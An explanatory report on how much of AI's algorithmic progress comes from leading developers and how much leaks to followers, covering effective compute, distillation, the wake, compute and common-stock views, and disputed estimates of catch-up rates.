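# How much of AI's algorithmic progress comes from the leading developers, and how much of it reaches their competitors

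## Effective compute and how a lead is measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the decline over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. It is one of two ways that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, improve. The other is to use more computation, which developers do by buying more chips, running them for longer and training bigger models on more text.

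A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models, and competitors tend to match those models some months later. The leader is the developer with the most capable models at a given time, and a follower is a developer whose best models trail by months rather than years. Followers get some of the leader's better methods, for instance through published papers or staff who change employers. This is called leakage, whether the route is lawful or not. The amount of leakage affects how long a lead can last and how fast the whole field moves.

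### Training compute and scaling

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation that training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, an increase of roughly 70 times at each step.

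More training compute gives a more capable model, and the relationship is regular enough that researchers speak of scaling laws. But the returns diminish steeply. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, test loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen) fell as the 1/20th power of compute, so halving the loss required about a million times as much compute, or 20 doublings. A modest fall in loss can go with a large change in what a model can do. Still, the ratio between two compute budgets matters, not the difference between them. An extra 10²⁴ FLOP doubles a run of 10²⁴ FLOP but adds one per cent to a run of 10²⁶.

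### Effective compute

Since more compute buys more capability, compute can also serve as the yardstick for better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues count a method as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. The factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute for a given capability is its compute efficiency gain. Multiply together all the gains since some reference date and the result is A, the accumulated gain. Effective compute is then

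E = A × C

where C is the training compute that the developer actually spends.

Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that scores 60 on some test, and a researcher then finds a method that reaches the same score with half the compute. If the developer adopts the method and still uses 10²⁵ FLOP, C stays the same, A rises from 1 to 2, and E doubles to 2 × 10²⁵. The new model scores above 60, matching what the old method would have scored with twice the compute.

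An early version of this calculation appears in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a study from OpenAI. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown about 300,000-fold, and image recognition methods had become about 25 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. The multiplication relies on a thought experiment in which researchers scale up the models of 2012 with more compute, parameters, data and some tuning, but no new ideas, until they match the systems of 2018. The compute this would take is the effective compute of the 2018 systems, in 2012 units. Nobody ran the experiment, and Hernandez and Brown called this part of their work speculative.

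A is a less solid quantity than C, for several reasons.

Algorithmic progress here includes better data as well as better algorithms. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. This report uses the two terms interchangeably.

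The measured size of a lead also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its successor, OpenAI's o1, an early example of a model that reasons at length before answering. On hard science and mathematics tests, the estimate for early reasoning models is about ten times as much. A test of factual recall could give a quite different number.

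It can also depend on scale, since some methods save proportionally more compute in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces this pattern to the switch between two network designs. The multiplication is also an approximation. Hernandez and Brown warn that gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict, so a method worth 2× and another worth 3× need not give 6× together. These problems could make A close to meaningless over a decade, but they matter much less over the months that separate a leader from a follower.

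### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

A developer can use a better method to reach an old score with less compute, or to reach a higher score for the same spending. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. (They count in dollars, so cheaper chips contribute as well as better algorithms.) Capabilities spread through the access effect, as each year more developers can afford what only the largest could afford before. But if everyone has the same improvement, it also lets the largest spenders reach levels that nobody has reached before. Pilz and colleagues conclude that big investors can stay ahead even while everything they have already achieved becomes cheap to copy, at least until performance on a task nears its ceiling.

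These effects correspond to two rates. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute requirement falls for a capability that has already been achieved. Frontier progress is how fast better methods and data raise the best capability that anyone can reach. People often quote a figure for one as if it measured the other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, distinguishes the two in its post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The figure in the title refers only to catch-up progress.

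Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress. An analyst can pick a score, list the models that reached it, and track how the smallest training run among them shrinks over time. Measuring frontier progress requires comparing the best new model with the one that the same compute would have produced using last year's methods. Companies rarely train that second model, and they have little reason to publish it if they do.

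The two speeds would be about equal if every developer had to find its own methods and every method saved the same proportion of compute at every scale. In practice, a follower has help that the leader lacked, most clearly from distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. On a catch-up measure, this is a gain of more than thirtyfold. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and DistilBERT performed slightly worse. According to the Epoch AI essay, a developer whose largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to reproduce its existing capabilities with less compute, but not to reach higher ones with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

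A follower also knows that the target is reachable, and often roughly how to reach it, so it avoids many failed experiments. Part of later models' scores may come from training aimed at the popular tests. These factors all make catch-up look fast without advancing the frontier.

Catch-up rates can also understate progress at the frontier. Measurement starts only once somebody has reached a capability, so it misses any efficiency gain that made the first success possible. Hernandez and Brown give the example of AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go. Scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to the same strength could easily have taken a thousand or more times as much compute. That saving came before there was a Go program of that strength to catch up with. So the catch-up rate alone does not prove how fast the frontier is advancing.

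### From a ratio to a lead in months

Suppose the leader has F times the effective compute of a follower, and the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. After t years the follower has multiplied its effective compute by G to the power t. It reaches the leader's present level when that factor equals F, so t = ln(F) / ln(G), or in months:

months = 12 × ln(F) / ln(G)

Effective compute is training compute times A, so its yearly growth, G, is the yearly growth in training compute times the yearly growth in A. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. (Setting F = 2 and G = 5 in the formula gives 5.2 months, which matches the dashboard's doubling time for training compute.) The growth in A, the software rate, is far less certain.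 If training compute grows 5× a year, a software rate of 3× a year gives G = 15, and a rate of 10× gives G = 50.

| Leader's advantage in effective compute (F) | Lead if G = 15 | Lead if G = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 2 months |
| 5 | 7 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 20 months | 14 months |

A tenfold advantage in effective compute is a lead of less than a year, and the faster the field moves, the shorter the lead a given ratio represents. The length of the lead also depends on how fast software improves, which is uncertain. The Epoch AI essay's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. A tenfold advantage could therefore mean a lead of 12 months at the low end of that interval or 5 months at the high end.

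The formula's result also depends on whose growth rate is used. The follower's rate gives the time it will take the follower to reach the leader's current level. The leader's rate gives the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The two agree only if both grow equally fast. Suppose the leader grows 15× a year and the follower, helped by distillation and borrowed methods, grows 50× a year. If the leader passed the follower's current level 10 months ago, the follower needs only 7 months to reach the leader's current level. The leader will also have advanced by then, so the follower will have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

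F is the leader's advantage in training compute multiplied by its advantage in methods, with both expressed as ratios. A leader with twice the compute and methods five times as efficient has F = 10, and so does a leader with ten times the compute and no better methods than anyone else. Leakage can reduce only the advantage in methods. If all of the first leader's methods leak to its follower, F drops from 10 to 2 and, at G = 15, the lead drops from 10 months to 3. The second leader keeps its 10-month lead because it has no advantage in methods to lose.

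Another way to measure a lead is to compare models' capabilities directly, without estimating compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of many tests into a single capability scale, on which the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. A gap of 0.2 units therefore corresponds to a little over four months. This method is useful because companies often keep their training compute secret, while anyone can test a released model. Its drawback is that the gap could come from better methods or from more chips, and studying leakage requires telling the two apart.

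### Three meanings of "share of progress"

"The leading developers produce most algorithmic progress" can mean at least three things, and someone can accept one of them while rejecting another.

A claim about how much algorithmic progress comes from the leading developers may be about origin (who invented the methods first), excess efficiency (who gets more out of a unit of compute than the common level), or dependence (how much slower everyone else would be without the leader).

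A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Over one year, three new methods appear, and each doubles training efficiency, so together they make training 8 times as efficient. The leader invents two of them and a university group invents the third. Everyone publishes immediately and adopts all three methods. Without the leader, other teams would have found one of its two methods within the same year and the other only later.

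The leader's share is two doublings out of three when measured by origin. (Shares must be counted in doublings because the gains multiply.) Its share is zero when measured by excess efficiency, since every developer ends the year with the same methods. It is one doubling out of three when measured by dependence, because without the leader the others would have finished the year at 4× instead of 8×.

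If the leader instead keeps its two methods secret and nobody else finds them that year, the share by origin is still two out of three, because secrecy doesn't change who invented what. The other two answers do change. The leader's efficiency rises to 4 times the common level, and the share by dependence falls to zero, because the others never had the leader's methods and would lose nothing if it disappeared.

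The three also require different evidence. Establishing origin means tracing methods back to the people who first made them work, which is hard when companies never publish the methods. Excess efficiency can be estimated statistically. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates the scores of 809 models on a broad knowledge test to the compute used to build each model, its release period and the company that made it, with a residual for whatever is specific to the individual model. The release period captures progress that all developers share, and the company term captures a company's excess efficiency, or "secret sauce".

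The study converts a company's advantage into a compute factor using the slope of the compute term. In its data, ten times the compute raises the log-odds of the score, ln(y/(1 − y)) for a score of y, by 0.79. A company therefore counts as ten times as efficient if its models score 0.79 higher in log-odds than those of a comparison group with the same compute and release period. The comparison group is small developers, and a stronger group would shrink every company's advantage. A method that the leader invents and everyone quickly adopts is counted as shared progress, so a small measured advantage is compatible with a leader that contributes almost nothing and also with one whose ideas all quickly reach competitors.

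Dependence matters most for the pace of AI progress, but it is the hardest to observe because we can't see how the field would have progressed without the leader. Any estimate must rely on indirect signs, such as how soon other teams arrive at the same idea on their own.

Three questions remain. The first is how much of algorithmic progress the leading developers produce, measured by origin, by excess efficiency and by dependence. The second is how much of that progress reaches followers who are a few months behind. The third is what a leader would gain by taking over a rival's chips, if doubling its effective compute is worth only two or three months.

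## Three views of what the leading developers contribute

People who study or run AI companies give roughly three answers to these questions. On the wake view, leaders make most of the advances, and followers progress as those advances leak to them. On the compute view, reaching the frontier depends on access to chips and little on secret methods. On the common-stock view, methods belong largely to the whole field, followers add to them, and the field would keep progressing without any one leader. Hardly anyone holds one of these views in pure form, and some people make arguments for two of them.

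Most of the debate is about American leaders and Chinese followers, but the three views would apply just as well to OpenAI and a smaller American rival.

### Followers in the leader's wake

An article in The Economist, which the Hindustan Times carried in October 2026, uses the image of a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Some experts think Chinese developers are in this position. On this view, they speed up when American developers do, and would slow down if the Americans did. The image fits catch-up progress well, since a follower's extra speed fades as it approaches the leader.

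Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, points out that most of the compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, not to final training runs. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so testing it properly takes a lot of compute. Some methods also save proportionally more compute in larger runs. One example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A developer with few chips can therefore test fewer methods and gains less from those it finds.

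The track record fits this view, since modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute. Ho concedes in a note that these discoveries may not have needed much compute, but he still thinks it significant that these companies made them. Talent could also explain the record, because the same companies can outbid others for researchers. Ho estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. If talent is the explanation, the leaders still make most of the advances, but giving them more chips would not by itself produce more discoveries.

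Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute". More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, which in turn make all the compute more effective. In the formula E = A × C, extra chips therefore raise A as well as C. If a leader has ten times a follower's compute and equally good methods, and effective compute grows 15× a year, its lead is about 10 months. If its extra experiments also make its methods twice as efficient as the follower's, its advantage in effective compute becomes twentyfold and its lead about 13 months. Anthropic expects this feedback to strengthen as AI models do more of the research, and Ho also thinks this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

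On the wake view, followers are only months behind despite the leaders' advantages because they learn from the leaders' models. A leader has no better model to imitate, so it increasingly relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, such as a hard mathematics problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques of this kind, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the article in the Hindustan Times. A follower can train on the leader's worked solutions and skip much of the trial and error.

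The American laboratories say much the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the rapid advances of some Chinese developers "in significant part" to capabilities extracted from American models. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that OpenAI, in a February 2026 memo to a House of Representatives committee, accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. Both companies have a commercial interest in this claim, but they are also unusually well placed to judge it because they can see who is querying their models and how. Anthropic's countermeasures might cost it 5–7% of its revenue, which suggests it takes the problem seriously, though a company might accept that cost just to protect its sales.

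Zhang Yiming, the founder of China's ByteDance, had less reason to flatter American developers. In July 2026 he told his staff that ByteDance would not use distillation to improve its models. According to a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase, he said that distillation would let the company keep closing the gap but make it hard to get ahead. He also acknowledged that doing without it was causing ByteDance to fall behind. His acknowledgment is evidence for the wake view's account of the present, although he is betting that a follower can learn to manage alone.

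Distillation helps followers a lot, but it accounts for only part of their capability. Researchers place Chinese models about three to six months behind the best American ones, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. If effective compute grows 15× a year, another three to six months corresponds to a factor of about two to four in effective compute.

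Anthropic is more ambitious and thinks the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing loopholes in chip export controls. If effective compute grows 15× a year, a lead that long requires 15 to 225 times as much of it as followers have. A smaller advantage could be enough if followers grew more slowly, as they presumably would with fewer chips and less to copy. For example, a follower growing 4× a year would need almost two years to close a fifteenfold gap. But the forecast combines two policies, so it doesn't show how much of the lead would come from stopping distillation.

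If followers depend on the leader, slowing the leader would slow them too. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, speculates that the United States might therefore be able to slow AI progress worldwide by restraining its own companies, without a treaty with China. The essay also concedes that Chinese developers pioneered several techniques that are now central to American models.

The water-skier comparison breaks down because followers can make progress on their own. The Economist's article itself describes much of China's progress as homegrown. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would be odd if they could simply copy the leaders. The most defensible version of the wake view is therefore that followers would still progress without the leader, but much more slowly.

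### Compute sets the frontier

Mertens and colleagues at MIT conclude from their regression that leading developers owe their position at the frontier mostly to scale, rather than to a "secret sauce". Between 2022 and 2025, the compute used for the best models grew far more than efficiency did, whether the efficiency came from shared or secret methods. A competitor with a much larger training run can therefore overtake a company with better methods.

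On this account, secret methods matter most below the frontier. Some companies are consistently good at making small models that perform like larger ones. This is commercially useful because small models are cheap to run, but it doesn't raise the best capability anyone can reach. Mertens and colleagues infer that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute. They also expect frontier progress to slow if compute can't keep growing at its historical rate, because more of that progress would then have to come from better methods.

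The study's data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, so they cover little of the period in which reinforcement learning became a major expense. The regression also counts a leader's widely adopted inventions as shared progress, so all of the study's numbers are consistent with the view that leaders invent nearly everything.

Ho reaches a related conclusion in his Epoch AI essay by asking whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could keep up. Gaps this large exist, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Greater efficiency helps the smaller developer catch up only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leader. If a new method makes both three times as efficient, the gap between them remains tenfold.

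Ho applies this test to the ways a follower might make up the difference. It could invent better methods faster than the leader, but he thinks the leader is more likely to do that, for the reasons already given. It could also copy the leader's methods, but the leader can copy too, especially from open models and academic papers, and researchers move in both directions. Copying also takes time, because even a follower that understood a new model's methods on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run. The leader's effective compute, growing at 15× a year, roughly doubles in that time.

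Training on the leader's outputs is the option that clearly favours the follower. Ho guesses, with little confidence, that it shrinks the gap several-fold but wouldn't close a tenfold gap. He concludes that compute most determines which companies can compete at the frontier, though he allows that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change this. The reasoning-model breakthrough came from OpenAI, a company with a lot of compute.

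Ho also suggests that Chinese models have trailed American ones by a fairly steady margin because the gap in compute has been fairly steady. This explanation is tentative, since total compute budgets are mostly unknown. Compute alone is clearly not enough, and he suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, were inefficient for their size.

Ho therefore partly supports both views. He expects leaders to find most of the new methods, as the wake view holds, but he disagrees with that view about what decides the ranking. In his account, followers get real but limited help from the leader, and their position still depends mainly on their chips.

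The American laboratories also combine the two. Anthropic attributes most past gains in capability to more compute, and it blames distillation for how narrow its lead is. When DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made chip export controls more important than before. Under both the wake and compute views, the developer with more chips has an advantage. The views differ on whether chips help mainly through discoveries or through larger training runs, which affects what followers can gain from the leader's spending.

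### A common stock of methods

DeepSeek is the usual example of a follower that also contributes to algorithmic progress. Ho credits it with multi-head latent attention (MLA) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and cites them as signs of great research taste.

While a language model writes, it keeps a record of the earlier text to refer back to. MLA compresses this record, so the same chips can handle longer texts or more users at once.

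GRPO simplifies reinforcement learning. Training depends on whether each attempt scored better or worse than expected, and a common approach trains a second network to predict the expected score. GRPO instead has the model try the same problem several times and uses the average score as the expectation, so the developer doesn't have to train and store a second network. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, and training makes the two successful answers more likely and the six failures less likely.

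Neither method neatly fits the definition of a compute efficiency gain. MLA mainly saves memory when a model is running, which barely affects a measure based on training compute. But reinforcement learning requires a model to generate enormous numbers of attempts, so more efficient generation also makes that kind of training more efficient. Counting training FLOP may therefore undervalue some of what followers contribute.

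The common-stock view also holds that followers would innovate because they have to. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes Chinese companies turning to algorithms and engineering to compensate for scarce chips. Their models rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also describes work by Alibaba and Moonshot AI on quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits so that they take up less memory. Moonshot AI has applied it during training as well as afterwards. Brookings cautions that distillation may account for some of these companies' results.

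Ho sees a version of this argument too. A developer that is short of compute has good reason to gamble on a risky idea that might save a lot of it, while a leader has more to lose if an idea fails in a giant training run and may stick to methods it knows. He doesn't think this outweighs the leader's advantages, but it would explain how followers come up with methods that leaders want.

If methods are common property, cutting off one source of leakage should hurt followers only for a while. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* makes this case for distillation. It says Chinese labs distill partly because China lacks a strong industry supplying training data, a market problem it considers far easier to solve than building advanced chipmaking machines. If distillation became impossible, it argues, demand for data would create the missing suppliers. This seems plausible for ordinary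 training data, but it's less clear that a supplier could replace worked solutions from a model more capable than any the follower has.

The common stock also depends on people continuing to publish. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba releases most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, and Meta, long the most prominent American advocate of open models, has wavered. A follower that gets close to the frontier has the same reasons for secrecy as the leader. So the common-stock view could be right about the past few years but become less accurate as followers catch up.

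### Fixed budgets and the "meek models" argument

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) offers a more theoretical argument for the common-stock view. It builds on earlier work in which co-author Hans Gundlach and others argued that "meek" models may inherit the earth. Neil Thompson, one of the MIT researchers behind the "secret sauce" study, also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

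A meek developer spends the same amount on training every year, while a frontier developer multiplies its spending by some factor. Both benefit from cheaper computation and better methods, so the meek developer's effective compute still grows by a factor a each year. The frontier developer's grows by a larger factor, b. If both begin with effective compute C₀, the difference between their losses after t years is

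gap = K × [(aᵗ × C₀)^(−α) − (bᵗ × C₀)^(−α)]

where K and α are constants from the scaling law, and loss means the part that more training can remove. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually shrink as well.

The gap grows at first, though. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from a 2022 scaling study that halving the loss takes about 90 times as much compute. If the meek developer's effective compute grows 4× a year and the frontier developer's grows 16×, the frontier developer halves its loss twice in the 3.2 years the meek developer takes to do it once.

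| Years | Meek developer's loss (start = 1) | Frontier developer's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 9.7 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The gap peaks after about three years and takes almost six more years to halve. In OpenAI's 2020 study, halving the loss took about a million times as much compute, and with that figure the gap would peak only after ten years. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that convergence may take a long time and that frontier models may pull ahead first.

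They prove that the same thing happens with any performance measure that rises smoothly with compute and has an upper limit. On a test scored from 0 to 100, for example, the two models' scores can differ only slightly once both are close to 100. If a measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. If performance grows faster than that, some gap remains permanently and may keep widening.

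The choice of measure can therefore decide the answer. For example, if one model fails at 1% of the steps in a task and another at 0.1%, their success rates per step are 99% and 99.9%, which look almost the same. But if a single failure ruins the task, the weaker model has an even chance of completing 69 steps and the stronger one 693. Task length can keep growing without limit as success per step approaches its ceiling of 100%. Fogelson and colleagues give chess as a case where the ceiling matters. Chess programs can go on improving, but a cheap smartphone already beats the world champion, and someone who only wants to beat humans has no use for a better program.

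The meek developer falls further behind in time even as the difference in test scores disappears. In the example above, it takes ten years to reach the effective compute that the frontier developer reached in five, and twenty years to reach what the frontier developer had after ten. A meek developer is also at a greater disadvantage than the followers in this debate, who trail by months and increase their own spending. If a follower raised its spending at the same rate as the leader, the ratio between their compute budgets would stay the same.

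The argument assumes that everyone shares the improvements in hardware and methods. Fogelson and colleagues call this a simplification, since a leader may keep its data and methods secret, but they argue that secrecy only slows the convergence as long as some shared progress continues. By their formula, cheaper computation alone would be enough for convergence. The slowdown can still be long. If secrecy cut the meek developer's growth from 4× to 2× a year, it would take 6.5 years to halve its loss, twice as long as before.

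Their formula also doesn't specify where the shared methods come from. It gives the same result whether several companies and universities each contribute a part or one leader invents everything and fails to keep it secret. In the second case, though, the shared progress would end if the leader stopped. So the meek models argument supports the common-stock view's claim that others catch up in the end, but it can't show that they would do so without the leader.

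### What each view predicts

Some of the predictions below come directly from the people cited above, and others follow from their arguments. The three views differ least on the effect of extra GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, because under all three a leader with more of them would produce better models. They differ most on what would happen if the leader stopped.

| | Wake view | Compute view | Common-stock view |
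|---|---|---|---|
| Who is more efficient at equal compute? | The leader, thanks to methods that haven't leaked yet | Little difference at the frontier, larger differences among small models | No lasting winner; followers are sometimes ahead |
| What happens when leakage is cut? | Followers fall well behind | Followers lose some ground, but the ranking still depends mainly on compute | Followers lose time, then find substitutes |
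| What do extra GPUs buy the leader? | More discoveries as well as larger training runs | Mainly larger training runs, and a lead that lasts while the compute gap does | Larger runs using mostly shared methods; the advantage fades on tests with a ceiling |
| What happens if the leader stops? | Followers slow sharply as they near its last level | The developer with the next most compute takes over | Others carry on, somewhat more slowly |

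## How quickly followers catch up, in compute and in months

The three views disagree about who is more efficient at equal compute. Outsiders can't observe this directly, but they can estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, and how many months followers trail the leader. The lag and the gap in compute together imply how efficient a follower must be. These estimates are too rough to settle whether the leader or the follower is more efficient.

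### The rate before reasoning models

The best-known estimate covers 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues collected results for language models from about 200 papers, tested 25 models themselves, and ended up with 231 models for which they had all the data they needed. They measured performance by how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection made up largely of newspaper articles.

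They then fitted a scaling law, in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters (N) or more training data (D). They added one thing to it. Better methods make each parameter and each token worth more, so the law uses "effective" quantities that grow over time:

effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

The fitted values of a and b are the ones that best explain why a newer model beats an older one of the same size. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

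Their preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, or about 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×. The 95% interval was about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year. Epoch AI now lists a much wider interval, 1.5× to 64×, based on updated data.

This rate is mostly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers now spend heavily on. The data also end before the first reasoning models.

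### Whitfill's objection

The formulas above make the strong assumption that every developer has the same a and b in any given year, which would mean that a university group and OpenAI are equally good at turning compute into capability. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can make the estimated rate too high or too low.

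Suppose the developers with the best software also train on the most data. Their models have low losses for both reasons, but the regression has no variable for a developer's software quality, so it attributes the whole improvement to data. This overstates the value of data and leaves too little improvement to attribute to the passage of time, so the estimated rate of progress is too low.

The opposite case would make the estimated rate too high. Whitfill imagines Anthropic with software so good that it can beat xAI using a modest amount of data. If Anthropic only wants the better product, it has no reason to use more. The best models in the dataset would then be trained on less data than their rivals, so data would look nearly useless and the regression would attribute too much of the improvement to time.

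Either pattern could be real. Developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments, so these amounts are unlikely to be independent of software quality. Whitfill proves that, under mild assumptions, the bias has the opposite sign to the correlation between software quality and the amount of data. He also simulated the effect using the dates and data sizes from the study. With a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. He warns against taking the size of these biases literally, because it depends on how much developers differ.

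The regression may overstate the rate of progress. Controlled experiments, which hold methods fixed and vary only the amount of data, give a scaling exponent for data of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the regression. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so if the regression's exponent is nine times too small, its rate is nine times too fast. The factor of nine applies to the logarithm of yearly growth, so a rate of 3× a year would shrink to about 1.13×.

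Whitfill calls this a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. But Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his essay for Epoch AI.

Whitfill thinks the lesson applies to almost every attempt to infer algorithmic progress from existing models. He suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or looking for events that changed a developer's compute without changing its software. A sudden chip shortage might be one such event.

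### Drawing lines through the most efficient models

In his 2025 post for MIRI, Aaron Scher used a simpler method on newer models. He took capability scores from the Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. The index is published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For training compute, he used Epoch AI's estimates with a few corrections.

For a given score, say 40, he kept only the models that reached it with less training compute than any model had before. He then plotted the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fitted a line. If the line falls by one unit a year on a base-10 scale, the compute needed for a score of 40 is falling tenfold a year. He repeated this for other scores.

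Two Alibaba models illustrate such a drop. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, plus 10% for later training, it took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and scored higher. That is an elevenfold reduction in compute, which would be about 46-fold over a full year at the same pace.

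The newer model also reasons at length before it answers. It generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimates that the run cost about $38 instead of $3.40. Alibaba's elevenfold saving in training therefore came with a roughly elevenfold increase in the estimated cost of running the tests. Prices vary a lot between providers, but it's still misleading to report the full saving without mentioning the higher cost of use.

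Scher's lines for different scores have very different slopes:

| Score reached | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× |
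| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2× |

The low end of the headline range of 16× to 60× a year is the median of these slopes. For the high end, Scher averaged the slopes on a logarithmic scale, weighting each score by how much he trusted its line and giving zero weight to scores of 50 and above. This average is 57×, but it would be about 25× without the score of 45.

The 30,000× figure extrapolates to a full year from a steep trend across six models released within seven months. In Ho's even more extreme example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month for a year, the total reduction would be a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. The two models actually show that one company used compute much less efficiently than the other, which is another case of Whitfill's point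 about differences between developers.

Errors in the compute figures also distort this result more than they would distort an average. The method keeps the models with the lowest compute, so a model with underestimated compute is likely to set a false record. A model with overestimated compute usually drops out, unless it was the first to reach its score. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates around 200× a year because a couple of models had wrong entries in Epoch AI's database.

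### Disputes over the 60× figure

A commenter on the post argued that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, drove the result. Many people think their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, and catching up with a wasteful model is easy. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter conceded that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the drop in the average was large for removing what was in effect one model, since Llama seemed to matter little.

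Scher had made a similar point about Grok 3. It was the first model in his data to score 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute, though nobody improved algorithms tenfold in that week. OpenAI's o1 probably reached that score before both, but it isn't in the data because its training compute is unknown. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, the line should start lower and fall more gently. The commenter expected that missing models would usually have the opposite effect and make the fall look too gentle, because they also include efficient models that would have set records.

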